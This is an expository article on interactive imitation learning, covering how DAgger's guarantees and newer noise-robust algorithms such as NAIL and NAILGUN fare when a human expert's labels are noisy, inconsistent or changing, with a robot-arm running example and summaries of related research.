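# Interactive imitation learning when the human expert is tired, inconsistent or changing

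## How interactive imitation works and what its guarantee assumes about the expert

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert, usually a person, instead of by trial and error against a score. Engineers use it when showing a behaviour is easier than defining success, as in driving a car or handling objects with a robot. In the interactive form, the program also acts on its own during training, and the expert gives the right action for the situations it reaches. Since 2011 this method has had a mathematical guarantee that, after enough rounds of correction, the program will perform nearly as well as the expert. The guarantee assumes that the expert answers every question correctly and behaves the same way throughout training. Human experts get tired, make mistakes and change their minds, so it matters where the mathematics relies on these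 assumptions and how much of the guarantee is lost when they do not hold.

Suppose a person is teaching a robot arm to lift a mug from a table and set it on a shelf. Ten times a second, the arm's sensors provide a state (joint angles, a camera image), and the arm has to choose an action, which is a small movement. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The person follows a policy π⋆, and the arm's software, the learner, has to find a policy π that does as well. Each attempt lasts T steps, called the horizon. Here T = 100, or ten seconds. Every step has a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for each step in which the mug is somewhere it should not be. J(π) is the expected total cost of an attempt under policy π, which is at most 100 here. The learner never observes these costs and has to learn from the person's actions alone.

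### How small errors compound

The simplest way to use those actions is behaviour cloning. The person guides the arm through several attempts, the software records each state and the action the person took in it, and supervised learning fits a policy to the records. Suppose that in the states the person visited, the learner picks a different action only one time in a thousand, an error rate of ε = 0.001.

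But the figure covers only the states the person visited. Eventually the arm makes one of its rare errors and ends up a few centimetres to the left of the mug, where the person never took it. The records contain no example of getting back from there, so the next action is close to a guess and may move the arm further off. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how one error leads to more in the same way in self-driving cars. In recordings of human drivers, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A cloned policy that has learned this pattern keeps braking after it brakes once by mistake.

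Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case, which Ross and Bagnell had proved the year before:

J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + T²ε

The bound grows with T² because a first error can occur at any of the T steps and can ruin the steps that follow. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, about one attempt in ten contains an error, and such an attempt can cost up to 100, so the average extra cost can reach 10. The bound is tight because on some tasks a cloned policy does incur extra cost proportional to T². The extra cost is much smaller on tasks where small deviations die out by themselves.

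### DAgger, step by step

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect the person's answers in the states where the learner actually ends up. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs for N rounds:

1. In the first round the person demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. In each later round the arm runs its current policy and records every state it passes through, including the ones to the left of the mug.
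3. The person gives a label for each of those states: the action they would have taken there. A request for a label is a query.
4. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and fits a fresh policy to the whole collection.
5. After N rounds the engineers test the policies and keep the best.

An optional setting lets the expert control a random, shrinking fraction of the steps, so that the poor early policies do not fill the data with states that later policies will not visit. Ross and colleagues found that the method often works best without this setting.

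Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off. The learner steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained hardly any recoveries. DAgger, at one lap per round, produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds. This took roughly 15,000 labels, or fifty minutes of driving at five steering commands a second. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario got stuck whenever it ended up pressed against one. DAgger visited those positions, obtained labels for them and learned to get free. The kart experiment is evidence that a person can supply the labels DAgger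 needs for about an hour on an easy task. Throughout that experiment, the human's joystick positions were treated as the correct steering.

### The guarantee

For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved that at least one of the N policies, call it π̂, satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε_N + O(1)

once N is of order uT, up to logarithmic factors. O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T.

The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the arm drifts to the left and the person needs two steps to bring it back on course, u = 2. If the wrong action drops the mug on the floor, the person cannot recover, so u is close to T and the bound again grows with the square of the horizon.

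The quantity ε_N is the loss of the best policy in hindsight. Of the policies the learner can represent, this is the one that disagrees with the labels least often across the pooled states from all N rounds, and ε_N is its rate of disagreement. If that rate is 0.001, the extra cost is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 plus the constant, compared with 10 for cloning. An error still occurs in about one attempt in ten, but it now adds 2 to the cost instead of as much as 100.

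The comparison slightly favours DAgger because it gives both methods the same error, although DAgger's error covers a wider and more difficult range of states, where a learner of limited capacity may do worse. The constant can also be larger than 0.2, and only further rounds will shrink it. The bound with N of order uT also assumes that the learner sees unlimited attempts in every round. With a handful of attempts per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee needs N of order u²T². For the arm, that is 40,000 attempts and four million labels, before any constants. The kart needed only 15,000 labels, so the worst case is a poor guide to how much labelling is needed in practice, but anyone who relies on the theorem for the arm is assuming that the expert will provide millions of labels.

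### The proof, and where the expert enters it

The first half of the proof bounds the learner's extra cost by how often it disagrees with the expert. It considers attempts in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest, so the expert takes every action at t = 0 and the learner takes every action at t = T. Each time t increases by one, a learner action replaces a single expert action in a state the learner reached, and the expert acts from then on. This changes the expected cost only if the two actions differ, and then adds at most u. Summing over T steps gives J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε, where ε is now the rate of disagreement in the learner's own states.

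It remains to show that DAgger finds a policy with a low rate of disagreement in its own states, which is awkward because every change of policy changes the states. Ross and colleagues treat the training as a repeated game. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i and afterwards receives a loss function ℓ_i, where ℓ_i(π) is the rate at which π disagrees with the expert in the states that π_i reached. The learner's static regret is its total loss over the N rounds minus that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret has a ceiling γ_N that falls to zero as N grows:

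(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) ≤ γ_N

The second term on the left is ε_N, so the learner's average loss is at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one of its policies has a loss no higher than that average. Applying the first half of the proof to that policy gives the guarantee, with uTγ_N as the constant.

Refitting to all the data so far, known as follow-the-leader, is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). This condition on the learner matters. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, proved that when the loss is a plain count of disagreements, there are tasks on which every learner that picks from its original set of policies has regret proportional to N. A learner that may mix policies at random can avoid this.

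The expert comes into the argument at four points, and a real person can fail at each of them.

The loss ℓ_i averages over all the states of round i, so the person has to label every state the learner visited, or at least a sample that does not depend on how hard the states are. If they skip the states they are unsure about, or stop after an hour, the learner minimises a different average. Labelling this way is hard even for a willing expert because, as Spencer and colleagues point out, online labelling can require a person to give quick commands without seeing them take effect.

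The labels also have to come from the policy that the learner is meant to match. In the proof, π⋆ produces the labels, serves as the standard of comparison in J(π⋆), and takes the controls after each replaced action. A person may not follow the same policy in all three roles. Their label for a recorded state may differ from what they would do when controlling the arm, and both may differ from what they would do at their best. We call the policy the expert would follow without errors the clean expert. The guarantee should have J of the clean expert on its right-hand side.

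Next, π⋆ has no round index, so the expert is assumed to follow the same policy in round 50 as in round 1. This is why it makes sense to measure the learner against one fixed policy. Li and Zhang's 2022 paper explicitly assumes a stationary, deterministic expert. It also defines dynamic regret, a stricter measure that compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round.

Last, u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. That depends partly on the task, since a broken mug can't be unbroken, and partly on the expert's skill. Someone who handles the arm well from a standard starting position may not know what to do when it is twisted behind the shelf, and a half-trained policy's mistakes lead to such positions.

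According to the 2026 survey *Physical AI*, adding corrections to the data helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

### What low regret means when the labels are bad

The no-regret inequality depends on none of the four assumptions. It holds for any sequence of loss functions, even one that an adversary chooses during training, so it still holds when the expert is careless. The losses then measure disagreement with the person's actual labels instead of clean ones. Low regret means that the learner agrees with those labels about as well as any single policy could, but whether the learned policy is good depends on the labels.

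Suppose the person watches the arm through a badly mounted camera and places every grasp two centimetres too far to the left. A policy that reproduces the shift agrees with all the labels, so ε_N is zero and the regret can be zero too, but the arm misses the mug every time. Now suppose the labels are accurate, but halfway through training the person decides to have the mug lifted by the handle instead of the rim, which changes the right action in every state. The best single policy disagrees with half the labels, so ε_N is 0.5 and uTε_N is 100, the cost of the worst possible attempt. The bound is then uninformative, even if the learner has no regret.

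Engineers can detect the change of mind from the data because the training loss will not fall. They will discover the shifted camera only when they watch the arm, since it leaves no trace in the data.

Even with a perfect expert, low regret can lead to a poor policy if the learner is unable to represent the expert's policy. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) gives an example about skiing, in which the expert takes a fast, difficult route. One of the learner's two available policies takes an easy slope from the start, at a total cost of 1. The other copies the expert's first turn, fails at the second and incurs a total cost of T − 1, which is 99 for T = 100. Every no-regret learner settles on this second policy because it agrees with the expert more often, even though its total cost is higher. The theorem still holds, because u is very large in this example.

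### Whether a clean expert is worth asking

For more than a decade the gap between T² and T was the standard argument for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, took much of it away. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the learner log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the expert's action, and which most practitioners use anyway. Assume that the expert is deterministic and that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Then after n demonstrated attempts, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

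8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from and R is the range of the total cost of an attempt. For the arm R = T = 100, so the bound grows with T and not with its square.

Their proof looks at whole attempts instead of single steps. Learner and expert produce the same states until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement during an attempt is the same whoever holds the controls. The share of attempts with a disagreement is therefore the same for the learner as for the expert, and each such attempt adds at most R to the cost. This is consistent with the 2011 bound, because an error of 0.001 per step still allows a disagreement in one attempt in ten and an extra cost of 10. The new result is that reducing the errors takes fewer demonstrations, by a factor of T, than the older analysis suggested.

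Foster and colleagues also built a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1, and proved that the expected extra cost of every method on it, interactive or not, is at least a constant times T/n. So no interactive method can beat cloning on every task. When the expert acts partly at random, as people do when two ways round an obstacle are equally good, the number of attempts needed can grow with T² again, and interaction does not prevent this in general.

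The result is strongest when one set of parameters governs all T steps, as in nearly all practical systems. DAgger keeps an advantage when each step has its own policy. The experts in the experiments were neural networks, and each learner shared its expert's architecture, so it could represent the expert's policy. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow on a bracket-matching task, which Foster and colleagues attribute to experts that become more complex as the sequences get longer. They expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. In their two-step example, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but the correction at the second step is easy to learn. A learner that can query the expert therefore needs only a few attempts, while a cloner has to master the first move.

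Foster and colleagues count attempts, so a demonstration counts the same as an attempt with 100 labelled states. Li and Zhang (2024) dispute this measure in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* and count individual labels instead. Their DAgger variant, Stagger, requests one label per round, in a state picked at random from the learner's latest attempt. Its extra cost is of order uT·log|Π|/N after N labels. Let C be the price of such a label relative to one recorded step of a demonstration. For the same money, cloning has a bound of order RT·log|Π|/(CN), so interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. For the arm, R/u is 50, so interaction could have the better guarantee even if a label cost many times as much as a demonstrated step.

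Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots with T = 1000 and pretrained networks as experts. When queried and demonstrated labels counted equally, Stagger often needed far fewer labels than cloning. With half as many labels, it did about as well as cloning on several tasks, though the gain was small on the easier ones. They also found that it can be best to start with demonstrations, so that early policies do not fail at once, and to query the expert afterwards. I would put more weight on the accounting than on the simulations, because C can't be measured with a simulated expert. A network needs no more computation to label an odd state than any other, while a person has to work out what is going on in it.

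Other replies question whether the learner can represent the expert's policy at all. With a human expert, it often cannot. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the examples of a driver at a junction who understands a hand signal that the car's software cannot read, and a humanoid robot whose body cannot exactly repeat a human movement. Spencer and colleagues argued in 2021 that cloning is enough when the learner can represent the expert's policy, and found that the usual benchmarks were all of this easy kind. They considered interaction unavoidable when the learner cannot represent the policy and the expert never visits some of the states the learner will reach.

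Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the distinction using language models as both student and expert. When the expert was a further-trained copy of the student, plain cloning matched the expert on arithmetic and mathematics problems, and interaction improved neither accuracy nor speed. When the student could not represent the expert, cloning fell well short. They proved that this obstacle to cloning exists even at T = 1, where errors cannot compound. Their result applies only partly to human experts, because their interactive setting requires the exact probability the expert assigns to the student's answer, which no human can provide.

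In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learning from ordinary expert actions. They show that a learner that can query the expert doesn't need to be able to represent the expert's policy, as long as it can represent the expert's value function, which measures how well things turn out after each action if the expert carries on from there. They also prove that, in general, no offline method can succeed with this alone. In simulations with ten rounds of queries, their algorithm OVI beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The number of queries in its guarantee grows at least with the fifth power of T, so for human experts the simulations are more encouraging than the guarantee.

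A robot arm's continuous movements give a further reason to query the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that cloning a smooth, deterministic expert with a similarly simple policy can lead to errors that grow exponentially with T, and that if the physical system may be unstable, no method without interaction avoids this. These are worst-case results, and the walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. All these results still assume that the expert's labels are free of errors. For labels that are wrong with some probability η, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate and stronger case for interaction.

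## Random mistakes in the labels

Suppose the arm has only two actions, left and right, and the person labelling its states accidentally presses the wrong button with probability η, independently each time. The learner can count how often a policy disagrees with the recorded labels, but it needs the rate of disagreement with the labels the person meant to give.

### How flipped labels change the loss

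Let ℓ(π) be the rate at which policy π disagrees with the clean expert, and ℓ̃(π) the rate at which it disagrees with the labels. Where π picks the clean action, it disagrees with the label only if the person slipped, which has probability η. Where π picks the wrong action, it disagrees with the label unless the person slipped, which has probability 1 − η. Together:

ℓ̃(π) = η(1 − ℓ(π)) + (1 − η)ℓ(π) = η + (1 − 2η)ℓ(π)

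Manwani and Sastry (2011) derive this formula for classifiers in general in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*. The noise adds the same constant to every policy's loss and shrinks the differences between policies by the factor 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, a perfect policy disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a policy that is wrong in 10% of states disagrees with 26%. The better policy still has the lower loss for any η below one half.

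Under this noise, the guarantee of Ross and colleagues is much looser than it needs to be. In its term uTε_N, ε_N now measures disagreement with the noisy labels, which is at least η even for the best policy, so the bound cannot fall below uTη. For the arm, with u = 2, T = 100 and η = 0.2, this minimum is 40 out of a worst possible cost of 100, and further rounds do not lower it.

The floor comes from charging the learner for slips that it may not have copied. The no-regret inequality compares two noisy losses, so the constant η cancels, and dividing by 1 − 2η leaves a statement about clean losses:

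(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) ≤ γ_N / (1 − 2η)

The clean excess loss is 1.67 times the noisy excess loss at η = 0.2 and 10 times at η = 0.45. If the learner can represent the clean expert's policy, the second term on the left is zero, and with enough rounds the learner makes fewer mistakes than the person who taught it, though it needs more labels to do so. With a handful of attempts per round, sampling error makes γ_N shrink only as 1/√N, so the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the 1.67 or 10. For the arm, the 40,000 attempts required by the worst-case theorem become about 111,000 at η = 0.2 and 4 million at η = 0.45.

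The formula holds for a plain count of disagreements, which is hard to minimise directly. Manwani and Sastry show that squared error also tolerates a uniform error rate when the learner is a linear classifier, because the flips multiply the best weights by 1 − 2η and leave the sign of every prediction unchanged. They found no such tolerance in other common losses, such as hinge and exponential. This narrows the choice of loss for DAgger, since Li and Zhang had shown that a learner that picks from its original policies cannot always achieve low regret on the plain count.

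Neural networks usually fit probabilities, which offers another way to avoid copying random mistakes. With enough data, such a network learns, for example, that the person presses "left" 80% of the time in a given state. It avoids the person's slips if it always chooses the likelier action, but repeats them at the same rate if it samples from the fitted probabilities.

### When the error rate depends on the state

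People slip more in some states than in others, so let η_s be the error rate in state s. The weight on a disagreement in that state is 1 − 2η_s, which is negative when η_s exceeds one half. Suppose the arm has twisted behind the shelf, the camera shows it from the far side, and the person presses the wrong button 60% of the time. The learner lowers its noisy loss by choosing the wrong action there, and more labels only make it more certain. If 2% of its states are like this, the extra cost can reach uT × 0.02 = 4. The learner can't detect the problem from the labels, because a person who prefers the other action and slips 40% of the time would produce the same labels.

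Uneven noise can mislead a learner even when every η_s is below one half. In an example by Manwani and Sastry, the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the learner can draw only straight lines. The best line misclassifies two of 16 points. They then give one of those two points an error rate of 0.125 and three other points an error rate of 0.4. A line that misclassifies four points now has the lower noisy loss, because three mistakes with weight 0.2 count for less than one with weight 0.75. The problem disappears if some available policy makes no mistakes on the clean labels. A learner that cannot represent its expert will therefore give up accuracy where the person is unsure to gain it where the person is reliable.

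With more than two actions, the threshold of one half no longer applies in general. The clean action must be the most common label, which requires a positive margin between its probability and that of the next most likely label. With two actions, this margin is 1 − 2η. With ten actions and slips spread evenly over the other nine, it stays positive until η reaches 0.9. If all the slips land on the same wrong action, the limit is again one half.

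### Why noise does more harm in demonstrations

So far the noise has affected only the recorded labels. In a demonstration the person controls the arm, so a slip also moves it. Suppose that a slip drops the mug. At η = 0.05, the chance of completing 100 steps without a slip is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so nearly every recording ends with the mug on the floor and doesn't show how to place it on the shelf. During a query the learner controls the arm, so a wrong label enters the data but doesn't affect the arm's movement or the next state the person labels.

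Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved how large the difference can be in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*. They constructed a task where the noisy expert has a margin above one quarter in every state that the clean expert would visit. On this task, any method that learns only from recorded noisy demonstrations needs on the order of 2^T of them to come within 1/8 of the clean expert's performance with probability 3/4. For T = 100, that is about 10^30 demonstrations. Their interactive algorithm, designed mainly to reduce queries, avoids this exponential growth.

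The same lower bound applies to AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger in which the expert takes over partway through an attempt and finishes it. The learner judges its action by how the attempt turns out, and a noisy expert's later mistakes spoil that outcome. Interaction therefore helps only if the noisy expert labels states without taking control.

The bound is a worst case, and it depends on mistakes that can't be undone. A demonstrator who bumps the mug and straightens it still reaches the shelf, and the recording includes a recovery that a flawless demonstration would lack. In 2017, Laskey and colleagues used this idea in DART, which deliberately adds noise to an expert's demonstrations.

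### How the gap grows with the length of the task

Sriraman and colleagues worked out how the gap depends on the noise level, for any set of policies and any task. Their noisy expert follows the clean policy most of the time and a noise policy ν the rest:

π⋆_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π⋆(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

Here η is the weight on the noise. If each state has one right action, the expert's error rate is somewhat lower than η, because an action drawn from ν can be right by chance. The noise may depend on the state.

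They measure success by the squared Hellinger distance between two policies' distributions over whole runs:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where the sum covers every possible run x. D is 0 if the policies produce the same runs with the same probabilities, and 1 if they have no run in common. When the clean expert is deterministic, a learner at distance D from it has an extra cost of at most 4R·D, with R = 100 for the arm.

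Take the offline case first, and let the learner know both η and ν. It can then search for the policy π whose noisy version π_η best explains the n recorded demonstrations. Standard statistics guarantee that this noisy version will be close to the noisy expert. But the clean policies can be much further apart than their noisy versions, and with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee for the clean distance is, up to a constant,

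(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(T+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

κ comes from a condition explained below and equals 1 when all the policies are deterministic. The middle factor sets how many more demonstrations the noise requires. In the proof, Sriraman and colleagues work backwards from the last step. A difference between two policies at a late step appears in the recordings only if noise has not already taken the run off course, and each earlier step multiplies the visible difference by 1 − η. The last two powers of 1 − η come from the blurring of the actions themselves.

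A chain of T states shows that the exponential factor is unavoidable. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the others lead to a dead end. Two candidate policies differ only at the last state, and any noisy action before then leads to the dead end. Without noise, a single demonstration is enough to distinguish the two policies. With η = 0.2 and T = 100, only about one demonstration in four billion reaches the last state.

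If the learner acts and the noisy expert only labels, the factor (1 − η)^−(T+2) shrinks to (1 − η)^−2. Sriraman and colleagues compare the noisy expert's labels on the states the learner visits with the learner's own answers on those states, with the same noise added. If the two sets of labels are hard to tell apart, the two policies without noise are also close. The exponent does not depend on T because a wrong label does not change which states come next. The table gives both factors for a task of 100 steps.

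| Noise weight η | Demonstrations with no noisy step | Offline factor (1 − η)^−(T+2) | Online factor (1 − η)^−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 190 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5 billion | 7.7 billion | 1.56 |

The offline factor becomes a serious problem once η is well above 1/T. If the expert slips about once per attempt, the engineers need less than three times as many demonstrations, even in the worst case. At one slip in every twenty steps, the engineers already have a strong reason to ask for labels instead, provided that slips do ruin an attempt.

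### The domination condition

The factors in the table apply in full only if the noise does not drown out rare but deliberate actions. Sriraman and colleagues require that, in every state and for every action that either of the two policies π and π′ might take,

ν(a | s) ≤ κ (π(a | s) + π′(a | s))

They call this κ-domination. Deterministic policies satisfy it with κ = 1, because an action that one of them takes has probability 1 on the right-hand side. The condition is harder to satisfy when policies act partly at random. Suppose one candidate policy never grasps the mug by its rim, another does so with a small probability q, and half of a person's slips are rim grasps. The distance between the two policies is of order q without noise, but of order q² with it. For q = 0.001, the learner must therefore detect a difference roughly a thousand times smaller than the one between the clean policies.

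Without the condition, the clean distance is at most of order √(T·D′)/(1 − η), where D′ is the distance between the two sets of labels. The bound again depends on T, though as a square root instead of an exponential, and Sriraman and colleagues prove that this dependence is necessary. Because the bound also grows with the square root of D′, the learner must match the labels a hundred times more closely to get ten times closer to the clean expert.

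### NAIL and NAILGUN

The comparison says what the learner gains by matching the labels, and Sriraman and colleagues add an algorithm that does the matching. NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) keeps a weight for every policy the learner can represent, all equal at first. In each round:

1. The learner runs a mixture of the policies, in proportion to their weights.
2. The noisy expert labels every state of that run.
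3. For each policy, the learner computes the probability that the policy's noisy version would have produced those labels, takes the T-th root, and multiplies the policy's weight by the result.

After N rounds, NAIL returns the mixture from a round chosen at random. Its expected distance from the clean expert is at most of order

(T / (1 − η)) · √(log|Π| / N)

and this holds without the domination condition. To reach a distance ε, the learner needs on the order of T² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds. Their lower bound for this general case grows with T instead of T², so a better algorithm might save a factor of T. With a million candidate policies, T = 100, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 20 million rounds, ignoring constants. The gain over an exponential is real, but no person will label 20 million attempts, and no computer can keep a separate weight for every setting of a neural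 network. Sriraman and colleagues themselves describe NAIL as a theoretical algorithm.

NAIL also requires the values of η and ν, which nobody knows for a human expert. Without these values, it may be impossible to identify the clean expert. If a person grasps the mug by the handle 80% of the time and by the rim 20% of the time, they may always intend to use the handle but sometimes slip, or they may like using the rim now and then. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels would not help the learner tell which is right.

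NAILGUN, their algorithm for unknown noise, rules out the second explanation by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic. It also assumes that the noise policy gives no action a probability above ρ, and that η is at most α, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. The right label then has probability at least 1 − α and each wrong label at most αρ, so the margin is positive in every state. Unlike NAIL, NAILGUN has the learner play the action with the most weight behind it instead of choosing at random. It also changes the weight update, multiplying a policy's weight by r = √((1 − α)/(αρ)) for each label the policy agrees with. For α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, r is about 6.3.

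The expected distance from the clean expert is then at most of order

log|Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² N)

in which T does not appear. The proof follows the total weight on other policies relative to the weight on the clean expert's. If the learner makes a mistake during a run, then policies holding at least half of all the weight must disagree with the clean expert somewhere on that run. The noisy labels favour the clean expert in those states, so on average the relative weight of these policies falls by a constant factor. This can happen only so many times before the clean expert's policy dominates. With a million policies, α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the explicit version of the bound gives a distance of 0.1 after just under 1,000 runs, or about 100,000 labels. That is within reach of a determined team, though the computer still has to keep a million weights.

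With two actions, ρ can be close to 1 because the noise may always pick the wrong action. The condition then becomes α < ½, and the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α)², as in the flipped-label derivation. When the labels are close to a coin toss, querying the expert in the learner's own states does not reduce this factor.

### Experiments with corrupted models

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas in on-policy distillation, a form of interactive imitation between two language models. A small model, the student, writes an answer, and a larger one, the teacher, then gives feedback on each token (a word or piece of a word). The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes the common version, in which the feedback on a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the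 student's.

The experiments kept two ideas from the theory and replaced the weights with ordinary gradient training. The student writes its answer by always taking its most probable token, whereas standard distillation samples tokens at random. Training then compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each point of that answer. In the variant NAIL-F, the teacher names a next token and the student learns to predict it, so a person could in principle play the teacher. In NAIL-R, the student proposes a token and the teacher gives the exact probability it assigns to that token, which a person cannot do. OPD-F and OPD-R are the standard versions, which use the same two kinds of feedback on sampled answers. The fifth method was behaviour cloning on the teacher's own answers.

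In the first task, a small transformer added 31 numbers between 0 and 6, modulo 7, and wrote down each running total. The expert was a similar model with perfect accuracy, which the experimenters corrupted. At η = 0.2, the expert wrote a random digit one time in five until its first wrong total, and after that all its answers were random. Only about three demonstrations in a thousand had no wrong totals. NAIL-F and NAIL-R reached perfect accuracy, while cloning, OPD-F and OPD-R had learned nothing after more than a million runs. With an uncorrupted expert, cloning learned fastest.

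Much of this large effect comes from how the corruption was designed. In the theory, an expert that makes a mistake at one step may answer correctly at the next. In the experiment, a single wrong total from either the student or the expert makes all the remaining feedback useless. A student that samples its answers will make an early error by chance and get no help afterwards, which is why OPD-F stayed near chance even at η = 0. The experiment mainly shows the value of keeping the learner on a path where the expert can still help, and is a weaker test of robustness to independent mistakes.

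Sriraman and colleagues also varied the number of summands from 3 to 31 and η from 0 to 0.2. The NAIL variants were stable across nearly all combinations. Cloning got worse with longer sums and more noise, as the theory predicts, but it sometimes learned faster with a little noise than with clean demonstrations.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was Gemma3-1B-IT, a small Google model, and the student was a version about a quarter of its size that solved 9.09% of the problems before training. To create noise, the experimenters raised the teacher's sampling temperature, which flattens its probabilities. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it wrote gibberish and solved none.

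With the teacher at temperature 1, all four interactive methods clearly beat cloning, and OPD-F and NAIL-F reached about 40%. At temperature 4, cloning and both standard versions failed, but NAIL-R improved on the untrained student even though its teacher could not solve any problems. According to the paper's main text, only NAIL-R learned anything, whereas according to the appendix, both NAIL variants passed the 9.09% baseline. The discrepancy matters for human teaching because NAIL-F is the variant that a person could teach.

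A high temperature is also an easy kind of noise to learn from, because it changes how likely each token is without changing their order. The teacher's most likely token stays the most likely, so a student that learns the probabilities well can recover it. A confused person may instead favour the wrong action. All the experts in both tasks were corrupted models, and none of the experiments used people.

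### When the teacher is the target, or gets worse in the learner's states

The advantage of queries also depends on the goal being to match the expert without its random mistakes. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, studied a student that only has to match its teacher as it is. If the teacher reveals the probability of every action, learning from the teacher's runs can be as efficient as learning from the student's. If it reveals only the probability of the action taken, learning from the student's runs can require substantially more data, because the student may never take the actions the teacher prefers.

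Liu and colleagues also built a two-step task on which common interactive objectives fail. A bad policy often visits a state in which the good policy would do badly. The good policy hardly ever reaches that state, but the training data come from the bad policy's runs, so the good policy looks worse and the learner never switches to it. When the teacher is human, the exponential gap favors queries only if the engineers want a robot that is steadier than its teacher, which they usually do.

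A more serious objection is that the comparison between 7.7 billion and 1.56 assumes the same η, meaning an equally reliable expert, in both settings. People may be less reliable in the odd positions that a half-trained learner reaches. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who knows what to do on an ordinary road but may not know in an emergency. They therefore require a clear margin only in states that the clean expert would visit, while NAILGUN's guarantee requires one in every state.

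Experiments with language models give some evidence of how much a teacher's reliability can fall. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cut off Qwen3 student models' answers to mathematics problems at different points and had a teacher finish them. When the student's answer was wrong, the teacher's accuracy dropped markedly as the student's part got longer. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared three teachers of increasing size on the answers of one small student. The teachers often favoured tokens in wrong answers or discouraged tokens in right ones, and the larger teachers did this more. Counting every such case as an error overstates the errors, since a wrong answer can contain many good steps. Still, the largest teachers tended to mark down nearly everything the student wrote, whether or not its answer was correct.

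A teacher that does well alone may thus be a poor guide to someone else's half-finished work. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes training the teacher to finish the student's answers before it teaches. The human equivalent would be to let people practise recovering the arm from bad positions before they provide labels.

The advantage of queries shrinks if people answer them less reliably than they demonstrate. With two actions, T = 100, and a person who slips on 5% of steps when demonstrating, the worst-case offline factor is about 190. If the same person mislabels 45% of the learner's states, NAILGUN's factor is about 100, so queries have lost most of their advantage at this length. They would regain it on longer tasks, because only the offline factor grows with T. If the person mislabels more than half of the states of some kind, the learner will learn the wrong action there,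 however many queries it makes.

### What the proofs need from the noise

The proofs for NAIL and NAILGUN assume that each label is independent of the others given the state, but people's mistakes come in clusters. At ten steps a second, someone who looks away for two seconds can mislabel twenty states in a row. With r = 6.3, a policy that happens to match all twenty wrong labels gains a factor of about 10^16 over the clean expert's policy. If the mistakes were independent, it would almost never gain that much. NAIL takes the T-th root and so reacts far less strongly, which is one reason it needs more rounds.

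As in DAgger's guarantee, the clean policy must stay the same throughout. The two algorithms treat the error rate differently. NAIL uses fixed values of η and ν in every update. NAILGUN's proof uses only the ceilings α and ρ, so the error rate can vary from round to round, or rise as the expert works, as long as it stays below them.

To choose a ceiling for η, the probability of a random mistake, engineers can estimate η by showing the person the same state twice, some time apart. If there are two possible actions and the mistakes are independent, the two answers differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 9.5% at η = 0.05 and 32% at η = 0.2. The test misses systematic errors, which produce the same wrong answer both times, so the estimate will be too low for a person who makes them.

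## Deciding when to ask the expert

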